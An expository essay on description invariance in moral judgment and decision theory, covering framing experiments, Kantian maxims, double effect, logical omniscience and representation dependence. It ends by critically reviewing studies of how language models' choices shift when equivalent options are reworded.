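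Premise 2 depends on description invariance. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about a runaway trolley that will hit five workmen unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will hit one. More people agreed with diverting it when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than when it was worded in terms of killing the one. If both wordings describe the same act in the same circumstances, anyone whose verdict would change with the wording must be wrong under one of them. But an intuition can be subject to framing without often being wrong. Demaree-Cotton therefore amends premises 2 and 3 to require a high enough probability that the frame determines the belief.

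Demaree-Cotton estimates the probability that a change in wording or order alters a moral judgment by subtracting one percentage from another. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about a seller who lies to the buyer of a defective car. The share who judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend was 88 per cent when the version with a stranger came first, and 66 per cent when the version with a friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the judgment of 22 per cent of people and made no difference to the other 78 per cent. Averaging over the significant effects she collected, she finds that about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same whatever the wording or order. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 per cent chance of error is enough to defeat justification, but she thinks 80 per cent reliability is probably enough for a judgment to be justified.

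The subtraction gives a minimum, since people who move in opposite directions cancel out. If p and q are the shares who give some verdict under two frames, the share whose verdict depends on the frame lies between

|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

For the car, this means a share of between 22 and 46 per cent. But a person whose verdict changes is guaranteed to be wrong under only one of the two frames, so if the frames are equally common, even a share of 46 per cent guarantees an error in only 23 per cent of judgments. Other errors could add to this, because a person who gives the same verdict under both frames may be wrong both times, and a framing experiment can't detect that.

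Her estimate is also based almost entirely on the effects of changing the order of the cases rather than their wording. The few changes of wording replace a named stranger such as "Jim" with "you", and she doubts that those versions describe morally equivalent cases, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) tested the size premise on descriptions of outcomes as good or bad, such as lives saved or lives lost. They combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When separate groups saw each version, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning their answers differed by half a standard deviation. When the same people saw both versions, the average effect was 0.67, but this was calculated with a different standard deviation, so the two figures are not comparable.

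Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published literature. A statistical correction that added 93 hypothetical results reduced the effect between groups to d = 0.22. If half of people accept a judgment on average, d = 0.50 means that roughly 60 per cent accept it under one wording and 40 per cent under the other, while d = 0.22 means about 54 and 46 per cent.

McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. They object that her estimate omitted many studies and that a difference between groups hides how much people vary. But a 20-point gap is about the size of her average, and the corrected gap is less than half that, so the effect sizes alone don't show that she was too optimistic.

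The meta-analysis covers less of morality than its title suggests. Of its 243 effect sizes, 116 come from the unmodified disease problem, 91 from variations on it, and only 36 from other problems. The disease problem asks which programme people favour. Demaree-Cotton excluded it because choosing a course of action differs from judging its moral status, while McDonald and colleagues included it because the choice affects other people's lives. They required only that the two versions have the same expected value, and set aside the dispute about whether the usual wordings convey the same information. DeKay found a much smaller effect when both descriptions were complete, so the average for strictly equivalent wordings may also be smaller.

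This evidence supports a more limited conclusion than Sinnott-Armstrong's. Someone whose verdict on the trolley case changes with the use of "save" or "kill" shouldn't rely on that verdict without checking it. How much checking other intuitions need depends partly on the stakes. McDonald and colleagues argue that a smaller risk of error may be too much when a mistake would be serious. But a few unfamiliar dilemmas are a poor sample of moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton points out that framing effects outside morality tend to weaken or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, as on abortion. Within morality, several studies found that changing the order of the cases did not alter judgments about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

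### Kantian maxims

Sinnott-Armstrong assumes in his second premise that the correct verdict stays the same when only the words change. Some moral theories seem to conflict with this assumption. Immanuel Kant, for example, assessed an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and asked whether the agent could will that everyone act on it. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it acts on the maxim "When I need money, I will promise to repay it and not do so". If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower's plan would fail.

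But the borrower could describe the same act with the maxim "When I need money on a wet Tuesday and the lender keeps bees, I will make a false promise". Everyone could adopt this maxim without much damage to trust, because it would rarely apply. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Kant's test is useless without a rule for deciding which descriptions of an act are relevant to its maxim.

Kantians such as Onora O'Neill answer that a maxim is the principle that guides the agent, not just any description that fits the act. To test whether the weather belongs in the borrower's maxim, we can ask whether they would make the same false promise on a dry Thursday to a lender who keeps no bees. If they would, the longer maxim is not their real reason. The verdict then depends on a fact about the borrower, namely their reason for making the promise.

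The answer leaves some cases unsettled. It can be unclear what to test when an agent has no definite principle or deceives themselves about it. Someone might also really be willing to lie only to beekeepers on wet Tuesdays. If Kant's test permits this person's lies, that is a serious objection to the test, but the objection doesn't depend on how anyone words the case.

### Intended and foreseen harm

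According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Diverting the trolley kills the man on the side track as a side effect, whereas pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley uses him as a means. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the victim weren't there. Diverting the trolley would, but the footbridge plan requires a man to push.

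Agents can try to escape the doctrine of double effect by redescribing what they intend. Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite, then claim they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. The trick seems to work because "intends" is not extensional. An agent can intend to stop the trolley with a heavy object without intending to stop it with somebody's father, even if the agent knows the object is somebody's father.

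Defenders of the doctrine have to say how closely a harm must be connected to what the agent intends before it counts as intended. Some include any harm that is practically inseparable from the plan. Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose. These standards can give different answers about a case, but each depends on the agent's plan and its effects, not on how someone describes them. Changing the wording from "save the five" to "kill the one" makes no difference under any of them, because the death on the side track is a side effect either way.

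### Different versions of one act

Consequentialists face a similar difficulty, although they needn't mention the agent's thoughts at all. On the simplest version of their theory, an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Suppose that Ann has $100 and three things she could do with it, with invented values for the outcomes:

| What Ann could do | Value of the outcome |
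|---|---|
| Give the money to the stronger charity | 10 |
| Give the money to the weaker charity | 6 |
| Keep the money | 4 |

She gives it to the weaker charity. Under the theory, this one act is apparently both right and wrong, depending on how we describe it. If we describe it as "giving the money away" and compare it with keeping the money, it is right, because 6 is more than 4. If we describe it as "giving the money to the weaker charity" and compare it with all three options, it is wrong, because 6 is less than 10.

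Philosophers have discussed this as the problem of act versions since the 1960s, when Lars Bergström wrote about how to choose an agent's alternatives. The verdict changed because the second description included an alternative that the first left out. A consequentialist can prevent this by always comparing the act with everything Ann could have done, described in enough detail to include every difference that affects the outcome. What she did is then wrong under either description. She was still permitted to give the money away, since the best option was a way of doing so, but that verdict applies to a kind of act and not to the particular way she did it.

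Philosophers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Suppose keeping the money is worth 8, and if Ann decided to give, she would choose the weaker charity, worth 6, even though she could choose the stronger one, worth 10. Some philosophers would tell her to keep the money because she would choose the weaker charity. Others would tell her to give because she could still choose the stronger one. They disagree about whether her predictable future choices limit what she can do now, and either answer applies however anyone describes her options.

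### Theories on which the description matters

A moral theory permits dependence on description in the strict sense if redescribing a case can change the correct verdict while the act, its circumstances and effects, the agent's thoughts and the alternatives all stay the same. Kantian ethics, double effect and consequentialism don't permit this, once their defenders have settled what counts as the maxim, the intention or the set of alternatives. A doctor who says "15% die" to frighten a patient may act wrongly where one who says "85% survive" does not, but this isn't dependence on description in the strict sense, because the doctor's words are part of the act being judged.

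Some philosophers divide acts so finely that "diverting the trolley" and "killing the man on the side track" name two acts. Someone with this view could permit the first and forbid the second without violating description invariance. But a person at the lever can't do one without the other, so the two verdicts wouldn't help them decide.

A crude subjectivism permits strict dependence. On this view, a policy is unfair because the person judging it disapproves on hearing it described. If Kahneman is right about moral feelings, the same tax schedule is unfair when someone calls the difference a bonus and fair when someone calls it a surcharge. Subjectivists can instead appeal to the attitude a person would have after learning all the facts and considering every description, but that restores invariance only if the person would settle on a single attitude. Bermúdez thinks that in some hard cases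 a rational person would not, and a subjectivist who agreed with him would have to accept that the answer depends on the description in those cases.

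## What a limited reasoner can be required to recognise

An agent can't deliberately give two descriptions the same value unless it can tell that they are equivalent. If 600 people are at risk, one subtraction shows that "200 people will be saved" matches "400 people will die". Other equivalences take years of work to discover. The standard theories ignore this difference in difficulty. Logically equivalent descriptions pick out the same act in Savage's theory and the same proposition in Jeffrey's, whether or not the agent can tell. Both theories assume logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent recognises every logical consequence of what it believes.

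Savage knew this was a problem. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to remove the assumption would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

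Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, gives a similar example. Someone can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. Anyone who knows what a square root is has enough information to work out that the box holds $200. In Savage's notation, taking the box is then the same act as taking $200, because no consistent state of the world makes the digit 1. But a real person doesn't know the digit, and a cautious one might sensibly take the $100.

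Lipman proves that an agent who maximises expected utility in the usual way must respond identically to any two logically equivalent pieces of information. Equivalent pieces of information rule out the same states, so they leave the agent with the same probabilities and therefore the same preferences.

### Checking whether two contracts match

Consider two travel insurance contracts:

- Contract A pays $1,000 if the traveller is ill and has a doctor's note, or if the operator cancels the tour.
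- Contract B pays $1,000 unless the traveller is well and the tour goes ahead, or the traveller has no doctor's note and the tour goes ahead.

A careful reader could easily miss that these contracts always pay the same. Contract B withholds the money only when the tour goes ahead and the traveller lacks either an illness or a note, and so does contract A. The pair is adapted from Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, who write the two conditions as

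(t₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ t₃ and ¬((¬t₁ ∧ ¬t₃) ∨ (¬t₂ ∧ ¬t₃)),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". They remark that only someone good at manipulating formulas, or with a logic-checking program, would see the equivalence. People can misjudge much simpler contracts. In an experiment from 1993 that Blume and colleagues cite, people offered more for insurance that covered hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered it for any reason at all.

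One can always compare two such contracts with a truth table, which has a row for each combination of true and false conditions. Three conditions give eight rows, and both contracts pay in the same five. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need 13 days for 50 conditions and about 40 trillion years for 100.

Cleverer methods are quick on many long formulas, but nobody knows one that is quick in every case. Deciding whether two formulas of this kind are equivalent is coNP-complete. This means that a difference is easy to verify once someone has found a row that shows it. It also means that a fast general method for establishing that no such row exists would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, and would solve a huge range of other problems they believe to be hard.

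Checking equivalence is harder still in first-order logic, which adds the words "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every pair of first-order statements, whether they are equivalent. A program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if the two statements are equivalent, but it may run forever if they aren't.

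An agent could avoid all this work by valuing every contract at $50. It would satisfy description invariance but would be useless as a buyer of insurance. An agent that instead values a contract at the full $1,000 exactly when logic guarantees that it pays must be able to tell whether any given sentence is a logical truth, and no computer program can do that for first-order logic.

### States built from the agent's own language

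Blume and colleagues propose a decision theory that does not require the agent to be logically omniscient. The agent starts with descriptions, and the theory derives the states of the world from the agent's choices, whereas Savage's theory takes the states as given.

An act is a small program, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, then buy 100 shares of IBM, else buy 100 shares of Google". The condition, called a test, is a yes-or-no question in the agent's language. The agent has preferences over the programs as strings of symbols. It also has a theory of the world, which is a list of tests it assumes to be true. Each combination of answers that the theory allows can serve as a state.

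The main assumption about preferences is called cancellation. Roughly, if two collections of programs produce the same results in every state, the agent can't prefer each program in one collection to its partner in the other. Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all the programs and its preferences satisfy cancellation, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which it always prefers the program with the higher expected utility.

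The agent that values one train ticket at $60 and $40 fits this theory. Suppose its language has two separate tests, "either train is late" and "both trains are on time", and its theory does not connect them. There are then four states:

| Is either train late? | Are both on time? | Probability | "Pays if either train is late" | "Pays unless both trains are on time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.4 | $100 | $100 |
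| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | $100 | $0 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | $0 | $0 |
| No | No | 0 | $0 | $100 |
| Expected payment | | | $60 | $40 |

With these probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility, even though it gives a probability of 0.2 to something impossible. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability of the states in which equivalent tests give different results, which is 0.2 here. If the agent adds to its theory that either train is late exactly when the two are not both on time, the second and fourth states are ruled out. The two programs then pay the same in every remaining state, so the agent must price them equally. Blume and colleagues' theory therefore requires a form of description invariance, but only for equivalences that the agent's own theory includes.

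The table also shows why the agent sees nothing wrong with the trader's offers. When it buys for $58 and sells for $42, it loses $16 in the first and third states. But in the second state it would collect $100 on the ticket it bought and owe nothing on the one it sold, leaving it $84 ahead. By its own probabilities, it expects to gain 0.2 × 84 − 0.8 × 16 = $4, which is the sum of its two $2 gains. The trader is sure of a profit because the second state can't happen.

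The insurance contracts need a further step, because their equivalence follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". To represent someone who misses it, Blume and colleagues allow states in which these words don't behave normally. For example, "the traveller is ill and has a note" might be true while "the traveller is ill" is false. Lipman also uses impossible states, but objects to adding all of them at once. A model of someone who might bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. He instead infers from the agent's preferences which impossible states it must have in mind. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) also defines actions through language. Making the minimum wage $15, for example, is an instruction to make a sentence true, and the agent's preferences reveal what it thinks the world would then be like.

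This approach can represent framing effects without establishing what causes them. Blume and colleagues apply it to Barbara McNeil's comparison of surgery and radiation, in which more people preferred radiation when they read about deaths than when they read about survival. On their account, some of these people did not recognise that "34 of 100 are alive after five years" means the same as "66 of 100 are dead after five years". This is hard to believe of the doctors in the experiment. They could have made the same choices if they knew that the figures matched but found deaths more upsetting to read about. Lipman explicitly excludes such people.

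Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) show in *Failures of Contingent Thinking* how to identify from an agent's behaviour which implications it fails to perceive, but they assume that the agent misperceives the problem. An experimenter could test that assumption by asking people directly whether one of two equivalent statements could be true and the other false. Blume and colleagues take no position on whether it is irrational to treat equivalent descriptions differently.

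### Probabilities that depend on the list of possibilities

An agent can recognise every equivalence between descriptions and still value the same bet differently depending on how it describes the possibilities. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green, and the agent knows nothing else about it. If the agent lists the possibilities as "red" and "not red" and assigns them equal probabilities, the probability of red is 1/2. If it lists them as "red", "blue" and "green", the probability is 1/3. A ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red is therefore worth $50 under the first list and $33.33 under the second. More computing power wouldn't help, since the agent already knows that "not red" means "blue or green".

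Halpern and Koller show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that the maximum entropy rule, though more sophisticated, has the same problem. The rule selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows only that half of all birds fly. If its language has separate words for "bird" and "flies", the rule gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If its language instead divides things into flying birds, other birds and things that aren't birds, each gets 1/3, and the probability of a bird is 2/3.

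Halpern and Koller then ask whether any rule could avoid this. They consider procedures that draw conclusions about some probabilities from statements about others. A procedure is representation independent if its conclusions stay the same whenever the problem is translated into another language in a way that preserves the logical relations between events and adds no information. They prove that when a representation-independent procedure starts only from certainties, such as "the ball is red, blue or green", it can give probability 1 to whatever follows from them and 0 to whatever contradicts them. About anything else, the most it can conclude is that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1.

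A simplified version of the argument uses the ball. Suppose a representation-independent procedure gives some probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, to a statement it knows nothing about. "The ball is red" could be a translation of that statement, so its probability is α. For the same reason, "the ball is blue" and "the ball is red or blue" each have probability α. But the ball can't be both red and blue, so the probability of "red or blue" must be 2α. Then α = 2α, which is possible only if α is 0.

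The result is weaker when the starting information includes probabilities other than 0 and 1. Some representation-independent procedures then go beyond deduction, although Halpern and Koller's example is contrived. It strengthens some statements of the form "the probability is at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise only deduces. Halpern and Koller made a stronger claim in an earlier version of their paper but withdrew it after Manfred Jaeger showed how to construct a counterexample. They do prove that no representation-independent procedure can treat unrelated events as independent by default.

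They also prove a result for all starting information, but it assumes a stronger condition called robustness. Suppose somebody adds a statement that links the agent's old vocabulary to a new one but implies nothing new about the old vocabulary. Robustness requires the procedure's conclusions in the old vocabulary to stay the same. Given mild assumptions about which information the procedure accepts, a robust procedure can't narrow the range that deduction allows for a probability, except by excluding the endpoints.

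A rational agent can still have a single price for the ticket on red. Halpern and Koller point out that an agent who starts with definite probabilities and updates them in the standard way will respond identically to equivalent information, because it can translate every new description into the language it started with. But the theorem shows that such an agent can't have derived its starting probabilities from ignorance alone by a method that works equally well in any language. Another agent that was just as ignorant could start with a different list and arrive at a different price. Neither would violate description invariance, which only requires each agent's own valuations to be consistent with each other.

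### Weaker requirements

If full invariance is too much to ask, an agent could be required to respect only the equivalences it has recognised. Hacking weakened the theory of probability in roughly this way. Under the usual Dutch book argument, an agent is irrational if it loses money in every logically possible case. Hacking treats a case as possible until the agent has ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. The agent with the train ticket has not ruled out the second state in the table, so its trades don't count as irrational until it learns that this state is impossible.

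An agent can satisfy this requirement by never comparing descriptions. Under Lipman's definition of recognition, no agent can violate it, because an agent recognises two pieces of information as equivalent exactly when it responds to them identically. That definition suits Lipman's aim of representing behaviour, but anyone who uses recognition as a standard needs independent evidence of it, such as the agent's answer when asked whether the contracts ever pay differently.

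Hacking's remedy for laziness is a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should gather information whenever the expected benefit outweighs the resources required. Suppose a customer values contract A at $60 and can buy contract B for $50. The customer thinks B is equally likely to be the same as A or a worse contract worth $20. B then seems worth $40, so the customer would decline it without checking. If the customer checks and the contracts match, the customer will buy B and gain $10. The expected benefit of checking is 0.5 × 10 = $5, which probably justifies filling in eight rows of a truth table but wouldn't justify 13 days of computing. But the calculation uses the customer's own probabilities, so a customer who is wrongly certain that the contracts differ has no reason to check.

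*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) uses the problem of side effects to argue that an agent who intends one thing need not intend another that it knows to be equivalent. A requirement to treat options alike when an agent knows they are equivalent should therefore apply to how the agent values and chooses them, but not to what it intends.

One could instead require an agent to treat descriptions alike whenever checking their equivalence would take little work. An agent that declined to check could then still be at fault. Someone would have to set the limit on that work, though, and the requirement is stronger than it looks. A lawyer might rewrite a long contract in a thousand trivial steps, such as changing "ill and delayed" to "delayed and ill". An agent that gave the contract the same value after each step would give the first and last versions the same value, even if comparing them directly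 would far exceed the limit. Lipman's model has a related difficulty. It requires that if one piece of information is at least as informative to an agent as a second, and the second at least as informative as a third, then the first is at least as informative as the third. He concedes that this excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think, which might be able to work out the second from the first and the third from the second, but not the third from the first.

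*Logical Induction* (2016) applies the limit on computation to the trader. Roughly, it requires the reasoner's beliefs to be safe from any Dutch book strategy that an efficient algorithm could construct. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This keeps the Dutch book argument but excludes traders who would need trillions of years to discover that two contracts match. However, the guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time, and the method provides no way to choose what to think about.

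*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this kind of standard to agents that make a series of decisions. Such an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate. An agent fails this standard if it never tests the hypothesis that refusing the trader's offers would pay better. But an agent that delays the test for a million rounds can still meet the standard, because it sets no deadline.

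Halpern and Koller compromise by requiring invariance only under a stated list of translations. The list might allow "colourful" to become "red, blue or green", but not "red" to become "sparrow". They prove that a procedure of the kind they recommend is invariant under a translation exactly when its starting probabilities in the two languages correspond. A designer can therefore choose the list, then build the starting probabilities to suit it. One such procedure assumes by default that separate features, such as an object's colour and its weight, are independent. It is invariant when someone redescribes the colours or the weights, but some translations that mix the two break this invariance.

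An agent can't satisfy this requirement by declining to check whether two descriptions match, because whoever wrote the list has already checked. This requirement is the easiest of these to test from outside, since a tester only has to see whether the agent treats the listed pairs alike. One audit of language models uses a fixed list of rewordings in this way. The agent doesn't need to understand why the pairs match, so it could learn the list and still fail on a rewording that isn't on it. Whoever writes the list also has to justify each entry. Swapping "85% survive" for "15% die" belongs on it only if the chooser can't reasonably learn anything from the speaker's choice between them.

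## Language models' choices when the same options are reworded

Researchers usually test language models for sensitivity to wording by comparing how often the models pick each option in two versions of a choice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) traces this work to 2023, when Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3, an early language model. Experiments on newer models seem to conflict. In some, the wording reverses the choice that most models make, and in others it makes almost no difference. Several of the experiments also changed something besides the wording, so not all of the results bear on description invariance.

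### Gambles for gains and for losses

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, which fell into a reasoning cluster and a conversational one, on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Each pair also had a version with losses, such as an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Varying the order, format and requested explanation produced 324 questions per model. Ge and colleagues also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

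To measure the effect of switching from gains to losses, they took one gamble in each pair as the reference and calculated how often the model chose it. Write p(gain) for that rate when the amounts are winnings and p(loss) for the rate when they are losses. Then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

The formula uses 1 − p(loss) because the gamble with the higher expected winnings also has the higher expected losses, so a chooser who goes by expected payoffs should take it when the outcomes are winnings and reject it when they are losses. Suppose a model takes the 5,000 gamble in 9 of 10 runs about winnings and 3 of 10 runs about losses. The difference is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2. If the rates for a second pair are 0.6 and 0.8, the difference is |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.4. The average difference is 0.3, so the model's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

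Reasoning models scored high on this measure and conversational models much lower. The switch affected conversational models more than it affected people, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

But unlike the two versions of the disease problem, these have different outcomes, since the chooser ends up richer in one and poorer in the other. Description invariance therefore doesn't say how the two choices should compare, and the score depends heavily on the chooser's attitude to risk. For the pair above, four simple choosers would score as follows:

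| Chooser | Takes the gamble, winnings | Takes the gamble, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Takes a certain gain but gambles to avoid a certain loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

All of these choosers could satisfy description invariance. The cautious one scores 0 because it consistently dislikes risk, while the one that behaves as Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts gets a perfect score.

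The last row also weakens the comparison with people. Ge and colleagues treated all 360 participants as one chooser, so p(loss) for people is the share of the group that picked the reference gamble. When the chances were stated outright, the group split almost evenly in its choices between losses. If p(loss) is 0.5, the difference in the formula can't exceed 0.5, however strongly each person responds to the switch. This limit doesn't apply to a model that always chooses the safer option.

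Changing the order of the two gambles is a better test because the options themselves stay the same. Reasoning models chose almost identically in both orders, but the order strongly influenced conversational models. People again behaved more like the reasoning models. Pooling is less of a problem here, since a shared habit of picking the first option would show up in the group's rate.

Ge and colleagues attribute the split mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Besides the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they compared versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B and found the same pattern. In copies of Olmo saved during training, the difference was already present after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and later stages did not systematically change it. The conversational Olmo model had started from an early copy of the reasoning model, so training on other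 kinds of answers may have undone some of the effect.

Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same benefit, and often moved choices further from the option with the higher expected payoff than asking for a single sentence did. However, the prompt asked for both a choice and an explanation, so a model could have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards.

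### Advice about the same probability

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the wording in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 situations in which someone asks for advice about health, money, education and work, or a legal matter. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 per cent chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 per cent chance that it will not. A neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. They presented each situation with four different probabilities and required seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

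This produced 6,644 complete triplets, meaning sets of gain, loss and neutral answers from one model about one situation and probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of them, or 32.41 per cent. Of these changes, 2,111 (98.1 per cent) were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 were directly between "yes" and "no". The direction of change was fairly regular. Under the loss wording, "uncertain" became "no" in 1,301 triplets and "yes" became "uncertain" in 681.

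Readers could also notice the difference. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that answers to the loss wording made the action sound riskier, with an average rating of 3.51 against 3.24 for the other answers. Answers to the loss wording also pushed the user more firmly towards a decision.

The gain and loss sentences are equivalent by the laws of probability, but they may not be information equivalent. Someone who asks a friend about a 40 per cent chance of failure may be more worried than someone who mentions a 60 per cent chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. The prompts also omit how much the startup could earn or lose, so both "yes" and "uncertain" are defensible. Under the test for a genuine violation, the changed advice is evidence but not proof.

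### Why the same wording has to be repeated

A model can change its answer between two runs even if the wording has no effect. If a model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "uncertain" 40 per cent of the time under both wordings, two of its runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent. An experimenter who ran each wording once would record a change in nearly half of all cases and might attribute it to the wording.

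The remedy is to run each wording several times and see how often a model disagrees with itself. Let g and l be the shares of runs that give a particular answer under the gain and loss wordings. Summing over the possible answers, the chances of disagreement are

- different wordings: 1 − Σ g × l
- same wording, averaged over the two: 1 − ½ Σ (g² + l²)

The first minus the second is ½ Σ (g − l)², which is zero if the wording leaves every answer's rate unchanged and positive otherwise. The excess over the repeat baseline therefore measures the wording's effect.

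Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the situations in a more conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Runs with the same wording disagreed in 7.12 per cent of comparisons, and runs with different wordings in 34.32 per cent. The gap of about 27 percentage points is good evidence that chance does not explain most of the changes. The main experiment ran each prompt only once, so its 32.41 per cent disagreement rate includes some disagreement that would occur without rewording. The 7.12 per cent baseline comes from only three models and may not apply to the other four.

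Chance also affects Ge and colleagues' score, because the formula counts a difference in either direction as inconsistency. With only ten runs per version, the coin-tosser in the table would score about 0.82 on average instead of 1. Chance does not lower the score of a model that gives the same answer every time. Conversational models were less decisive than reasoning models, so chance probably lowered their scores more. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups, since fifty runs gave much the same results as ten.

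### Letting models read more before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether wording has less effect when a model can learn more about the options. In four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, models chose between a safe option that saved 200 of 600 people, hectares or other units and a gamble that saved all or none. Each scenario had one version that described what would be saved and another that described what would be lost. Depending on the condition, a model either had no information cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven before choosing. The cards covered subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case.

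All six models answered without reasoning first. The table gives the wording gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under the gain wording minus the percentage under the loss wording. Each gap is based on about 120 runs per wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
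| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Across six models and three card limits, the gap was smaller with cards than without in 17 of 18 comparisons; the exception was GPT-4o-mini with four cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had also set a practical threshold, which required the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met it. The gap was at least 10 points and statistically significant in ten comparisons, and the other six were inconclusive.

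The smaller gaps don't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, such as a later effect or worse side effects. With cards, every model chose the safe option in at least 96 per cent of runs under the gain wording, so the cards could hardly raise that rate. Under the loss wording, reasons against the gamble had plenty of room to raise it. The prompt format also changed between the no-card and two-card conditions, but not between two cards and four.

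The cards may also have supplied information missing from the descriptions of the safe options, which are incomplete in the way that Mandel criticised in the disease problem. For the outbreak, the worst-case card gives the number of people not saved, and the benefits card gives the number saved. A model that opened both had a complete description of the safe option under either wording. To separate this explanation from the others, a study would need cards that complete the descriptions without favouring either option.

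Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69 per cent of decisions in the gain scenarios and 49 per cent in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference between the two. This doesn't establish that the cards made students less sensitive to wording, because the students chose how many to open, and those who opened several may have been more interested or less tired.

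The students' 19-point difference may not come from the wording either, because the topic and position of the scenarios changed along with it. All the students saw the outbreak and the fund first, described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, described as losses. They also opened fewer cards in the later scenarios, which suggests that their attention was fading.

### A vote described in two ways

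Wang and Zhang (2026) found the largest difference, reported in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote in which people choose option A or option B and some of them may die. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Models chose B in 4.3 per cent of runs when the prompt was about the individual's survival and in 68.8 per cent when it was about what happens to the group. Excluding refusals and unusable answers, the figures are about 4.5 and 76.5 per cent.

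Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent. The individual prompt has two rules: whoever chooses A survives, and whoever chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. According to the group prompt, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Taken literally, they settle different cases:

| Result of the vote | Your choice | Individual prompt | Group prompt |
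|---|---|---|---|
| Most choose A | A | You survive | Not stated |
| Most choose A | B | You die | You die |
| Most choose B | A | You survive | You survive |
| Most choose B | B | Not stated | You survive |
| Exact tie | A | You survive | Not stated |
| Exact tie | B | Not stated | Not stated |

So the prompts are not logically equivalent. A cooperative reader would fill most of the gaps the same way, as Wang and Zhang do in their own check. But each prompt leaves out a fact that favours the option its readers tended to reject. The individual prompt omits that people who choose B survive if B wins, and the group prompt omits that A is always safe. DeKay produced a 71-point gap in people's choices by selecting which parts of the outcomes to mention, and much of the 64.5-point gap here could have the same cause. The prompts also differ in that only the individual one makes clear that every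 living human is voting.

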